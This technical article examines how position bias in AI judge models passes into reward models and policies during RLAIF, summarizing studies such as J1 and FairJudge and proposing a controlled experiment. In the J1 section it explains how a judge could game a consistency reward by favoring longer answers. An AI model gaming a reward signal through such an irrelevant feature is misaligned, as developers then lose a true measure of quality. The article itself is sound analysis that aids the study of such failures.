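When a developer trains a system on a judge model's verdicts, errors in those verdicts can change how the system writes. A reward model learns from labels that the order of the answers may have influenced, even though it scores one answer at a time and has no information about which answer the judge saw first. Whether it learns this order effect depends mostly on whether an answer's position was related to anything in its text.

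### RLAIF: one label from two orders

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces human raters with a judge model. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on summaries of Reddit posts and on dialogue. The judge was Google's PaLM 2, in three sizes. It read a post and two summaries, and the researchers recorded the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2". They then swapped the summaries, asked again and averaged the two results.

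The table shows how often each labeler favored the same position in both orders, and how often its averaged labels agreed with people.

| Labeler | Same position twice (%) | First twice (%) | Second twice (%) | Agreement with people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 18 | 17 | 1 | 78.0 |
| PaLM 2 Small | 21 | 2 | 19 | 73.8 |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 56 | 1 | 55 | 62.7 |

The largest labeler favored the first summary, while the two smaller ones favored the second. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) also found that AI labelers favored the second answer, which was closer to the final instructions in the prompt. Because the direction of the bias varies, a developer can't apply one standard correction to every labeler.

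Averaging a labeler's probabilities across both orders can recover a preference that a single verdict would hide. Suppose a labeler gives the second summary a 95% chance of being better when it is better and an 85% chance when it is worse. The labeler picks the second summary in both orders, but the better summary gets 95% when shown second and 15% when shown first, for an average of 55%, slightly above even.

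Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train the policy (the model that writes the summaries). People preferred the resulting summaries to those of the starting model 71% of the time with the large labeler and 68% with the extra-small one, a difference that was not statistically significant. After an adjustment for length, both figures were 59%. A labeler that followed position on more than half of all pairs could still provide useful training data after averaging. The experiment can't show how much the averaging helped, because Lee and colleagues used it for every labeler that compared pairs.

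In another version of the experiment, the extra-small labeler scored summaries one at a time during training instead of comparing them. People preferred the resulting policy to the one trained on the labeler's pairwise labels 60% of the time (56% after adjusting for length). Removing the position effect may have contributed to this gain, but Lee and colleagues attribute it to scoring the policy's latest summaries directly, whereas the reward model in the pairwise version had learned from older ones.

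### When position is related to the text

A reward model can inherit a judge's order effect if one system's answers usually come first. If a developer compares an old system with a new one, always lists the old one first, and uses a judge that favors the first position, the old system will win more often than it should. The reward model isn't given the order, but it may be able to detect the old system's style, such as shorter paragraphs or fewer lists. It can then fit the labels by scoring that style higher, and the policy will learn to write that way.

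Testing the reward model on more verdicts from the same process would not reveal the problem, because those verdicts contain the same error. If the developer recorded the order and swapped some pairs, an order term like the one in *DIAL* could remove the effect before training.

A judge's preference for the first position can affect the reward model even if the order doesn't depend on which system wrote each answer. For example, listing the shorter answer first would teach the reward model to favor brevity. If nothing in the text is related to position, the reward model can't learn the preference.

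### When the order is random

When answers are shown in random order, verdicts that follow position act as label noise. They favor each kind of answer equally often, so a reward model trained without position information does not learn a preference for one style from them. The noise does shrink the differences the model learns between good and bad answers, and more data is needed to estimate them precisely. If position decides 18% of labels and the other labels are equally informative, the developer needs roughly 1.5 times as many labels for the same precision, or roughly five times as many if position decides 56%.

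This calculation assumes that position affects all pairs equally, but position tends to decide the verdict when two answers are close in quality. The loss therefore mainly affects judgments of small differences. That could matter little while a policy still makes obvious mistakes, but much more once nearly all its answers are good.

Smaller score differences can also affect the policy directly. Lee and colleagues combined the reward with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If every difference in reward were half as large, the penalty would be twice as large relative to those differences, and the policy would change less. The developer could compensate by reducing the penalty, but only after noticing the problem.

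### J1: rewarding correct verdicts in both orders

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the judge itself instead of correcting its verdicts afterward. They trained two versions of Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 22,000 synthetic pairs of answers in which the better answer was known. For 17,000 prompts from real chat users, a model produced the worse answer by writing a distorted version of the prompt and answering that instead. The other 5,000 prompts were math problems, with an incorrect solution as the worse answer.

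The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several outputs for each prompt and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. In J1, each output consists of written reasoning followed by a verdict. The basic reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A stricter version, the consistency reward, is 1 only if the judge chooses the better answer in both orders. To compute it, Whitehouse and colleagues put both orders of each pair in the same training batch.

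The table gives results on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of about 12,700 pairs with objectively correct answers. EvalPlanner is an earlier judge trained on the same synthetic pairs by a different method. The last column is position consistency minus the share of pairs the judge got right in both orders.

| Judge | Accuracy, average of both orders (%) | Position consistency (%) | Right in both orders (%) | Wrong in both orders (%) |
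|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 54.4 | 55.9 | 30.2 | 25.7 |
| EvalPlanner 8B | 52.7 | 74.3 | 37.3 | 37.0 |
| J1 8B, each pair in one random order | 58.0 | 63.3 | 38.3 | 25.0 |
| J1 8B, each pair in both orders | 58.8 | 63.2 | 39.1 | 24.1 |
| J1 8B, consistency reward | 58.3 | 71.3 | 43.9 | 27.4 |
| J1 70B, each pair in both orders | 72.6 | 78.1 | 61.2 | 16.9 |

Showing the judge both orders instead of one random order made almost no difference on this benchmark. This makes sense, because a random order already prevents position from predicting the right answer. The consistency reward raised position consistency by 8.1 points. However, Whitehouse and colleagues did not use this reward for the 8B and 70B models they compare with other judges, and they report no 70B result for it.

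The untrained model's accuracy was 54.7% in one order and 54.1% in the other, although its verdict depended on order for 44% of pairs. If the better answer comes first about half the time, a preference for one position raises accuracy on some pairs and lowers it on others. Testing for order effects therefore requires comparing the verdicts on each pair in both orders (a swap test), not just the overall accuracy in each order.

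### Consistent and wrong

With the consistency reward, the 8B judge's average accuracy fell slightly, from 58.8% to 58.3%. The share of pairs it judged consistently rose by 8.1 points, but it settled many of the newly consistent pairs on the wrong answer. The share it judged correctly in both orders rose by 4.8 points, and the share it judged incorrectly in both orders rose by 3.3 points. The accuracy figures imply a larger rise in consistent errors, from 21.5% to 27.3%. The two estimates may differ because some outputs contained no usable verdict.

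The consistency reward discourages a judge from relying on position, but it gives the judge a reason to rely on another irrelevant feature, such as length. When a judge can't assess a set of pairs at all, always choosing the first answer, guessing at random and always choosing the longer answer would each earn an average of 0.5 under the basic reward, provided that length is unrelated to correctness. Under the consistency reward, always choosing the first answer earns 0, random guessing earns 0.25 and always choosing the longer answer still earns 0.5. Whitehouse and colleagues did not test whether their judges came to rely on such a feature.

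EvalPlanner was the most consistent of the 8B judges in the table but also the least accurate, below even the untrained Llama model.

On JudgeBench, a smaller benchmark of 350 difficult pairs, the consistency reward raised the share of pairs that the judge got right in both orders from 42.0% to 45.4% and slightly lowered the share it got wrong in both orders. With so few pairs, these changes could easily be due to chance. The judge still seemed to favor one position. Without the consistency reward, its accuracy was 63.1% in the benchmark's original order and 51.4% in the reverse order. With the reward, its accuracy was 52.3% in the original order and 64.6% in the reverse order, a gap of about the same size in the opposite direction.

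Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version that scores each answer separately. It can't have a position effect, but it can give both answers the same score. On PPE Correctness, the 8B version scored the better answer higher on 53.8% of pairs and tied on 9.4%. If the ties were broken at random, it would be right 58.5% of the time, almost the same as the pairwise versions. The most consistent pairwise 8B judge got only 43.9% of pairs right in both orders. The scoring judge does better than that because order can't change its verdicts.

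### Training pairs with the better answer in one place

A pairwise judge reads both answers in one prompt, so it can learn to favor a position directly from its training data. If the better answer comes first in 80% of the pairs, a judge can get 80% of the basic reward by always choosing the first one. A reward model that scores single answers can't learn this shortcut from the same pairs because it never receives their positions. It can still acquire the bias if a developer uses the biased judge to label its training data. The effect depends on whether the order of the answers in those new pairs is random or related to their text.

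Test data with the same imbalance would make a biased judge look good. The position test in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put the better answer first in all 500 pairs. Qwen3-8B chose correctly on 86.4% of them and DeepSeek-R1 on 78.4%. Swapping the answers made 45.8% of Qwen3-8B's correct verdicts wrong, but only 7.9% of DeepSeek-R1's. Qwen3-8B was therefore right in both orders on about 47% of pairs, and DeepSeek-R1 on about 72%.

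*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar problem in RRM-7B, a judge already trained for reward modeling. Changing the order of the answers moved its accuracy on one benchmark from 75.8% to 29.6%.

The test by Zhou and colleagues can miss a preference for the second answer because it counts only verdicts that were correct when the better answer came first. A judge that always chose the second answer would have no such verdicts for the test to count.

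### Training judges against many biases

Zhou and colleagues also trained judges to resist 12 biases, including position, length and a confident tone. They added training pairs in which a misleading feature favored the worse answer, then used GRPO to reward correct verdicts. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained this way lost 10.8% of its correct verdicts when the researchers introduced a bias, compared with 20.7% after the same training without these pairs. These figures combine all 12 biases, so they do not show how much the position effect shrank.

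The judge became less sensitive to known biases but performed somewhat worse overall. Its accuracy on the unaltered pairs fell from 73.1% to 72.1%, and the share of JudgeBench pairs it got right in both orders fell from 53.4% to 49.7%. Its scores on the three other general benchmarks also declined slightly.

The judge may also have learned to count the misleading features against an answer instead of ignoring them. After training, it was more accurate with those features present (77.4%) than without them (72.1%). One likely reason is that the added pairs usually attached the feature to the worse answer, so its presence helped the judge identify the better one. The same could happen with position if a developer tried to correct a preference for the first answer by always putting the better answer second.

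*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) proposes training on balanced data in which a biasing cue does not predict the reward. A developer can balance position exactly by including every pair of answers in both orders. Length and tone are harder to balance because changing them may also change the quality of an answer.

In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a judge model in three stages. The first trained it to imitate written judgments, the second to prefer unbiased judgments to biased ones, and the third to give consistent results whether it scored answers separately or compared them in pairs. The second stage included changes to answer order, length and formatting. Agreement with human labels on one test rose from 69.6% for the original 8-billion-parameter model to 76.8% for the finished judge. Without the second stage it was 75.7%, so that stage added only about one point.

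Yang and colleagues do not report a swap test, so the size of any remaining position effect is unknown. Their consistency measure compares the judge's separate scores with its pairwise verdicts. The two matched in 65.5% of cases, up from 60.6% for the original model. The preferred judgments in the second stage came from a stronger judge model, so the new judge could have learned any position effect that model had.

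### Policies rewarded by a ranked list

Some training methods take the policy's reward directly from the judge's verdicts. The policy writes several answers to one prompt, and the judge reads and ranks them all together. One method in *Voting with the Graph* (2025) turns the ranking into evenly spaced rewards from 1 to −1, so four answers receive 1, 0.33, −0.33 and −1. If position causes the judge to swap the middle two, the better one receives a small penalty instead of a small reward, and the policy becomes less likely to write it. *GRRM* (2026) makes the general point that GRPO depends on the ranking within each group, so a reversed ranking pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

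These methods typically have no separate reward model to average out such errors before they reach the policy. If the developer shuffles the answers for every request, the errors have no consistent direction, though they still make each training step less precise. If the order correlates with features of the text, the policy can learn from the position effect even though the list is not part of its input. For example, software that lists answers as they finish would tend to put short ones first, and a judge that favored early answers would then reward brevity. A reward model trained on those rankings could learn the same preference even without position as an input, but shuffling the lists would only make its labels noisier.

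The position effect can be small on average. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) had judges rank answers from five models 15,000 times. An answer's chance of being ranked first varied from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position, compared with 20% if position had no effect. The study randomized the order for each request anyway, which takes almost no effort.

When Xu and colleagues averaged scores over rubric orders, the top-scoring answer changed on 21% to 38% of prompts even for GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with almost no position preference on average. Rubric order alone could therefore change which answer a policy or reward model learned to prefer, although some of the changes may only have broken ties.

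Ranking methods that forbid ties also force the judge to give equally good answers different rewards. If it orders four such answers by position alone, their rewards differ as much as those of four very unequal answers. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) lets the judge place answers in the same tier, and all rewards become zero if every answer ties. This avoids arbitrary rewards if the judge ties equally good answers instead of separating them by position.

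Using several judges helps only if their errors differ. *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards* (2026) trained policies on combined judge scores and warns that the policies still inherit biases the judges share. It also discarded the answers the judges disagreed on most, which could remove cases where only one judge had noticed a real safety problem.

### Evidence from the final model

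*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), a survey of more than 250 papers, lists position bias among the inherent weaknesses of RLAIF. But no published experiment appears to have changed only how labeling handles order and then measured the final policy. The tweet experiments came closer in design, since they trained classifiers on labels from different screen layouts, but they used human labelers and did not train a system to write answers.

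The closest RLAIF experiment varied the labeling prompt. Lee and colleagues trained one policy on labels from a short prompt and another on labels from a detailed prompt that also asked for reasoning. Labels from the short prompt matched human preferences 76.1% of the time, and those from the detailed prompt matched 78.0% of the time. People preferred the second policy's summaries to the first's 59% of the time, or 55% after adjusting for length, so a small improvement in the labels may have noticeably improved the summaries. Lee and colleagues caution that they compared only two policies.

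The reward models ranked in the opposite order. The one trained on the short-prompt labels predicted human preferences with 77.9% accuracy, and the other with 74.2%. A developer who measured only the reward models would have expected the worse policy to win, so an experiment on order effects needs to test the policies themselves.

A suitable experiment would use the same answer pairs and the same labeler in four conditions:

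- one system's answer always comes first
- each pair appears once, in random order
- each pair appears in both orders, and the developer averages the labels
- twice as many pairs appear once each, in random order

The last two conditions require the same number of judgments, so comparing them would show whether it is better to use a second judgment on the same pair in reverse order or on a new pair. Researchers would train several policies in each condition, because two policies can differ by chance even when trained on identical labels. People would then compare the policies' answers in random order. Researchers should also check whether the policies in the first condition moved toward the style of the system that the labeler's position preference favored.
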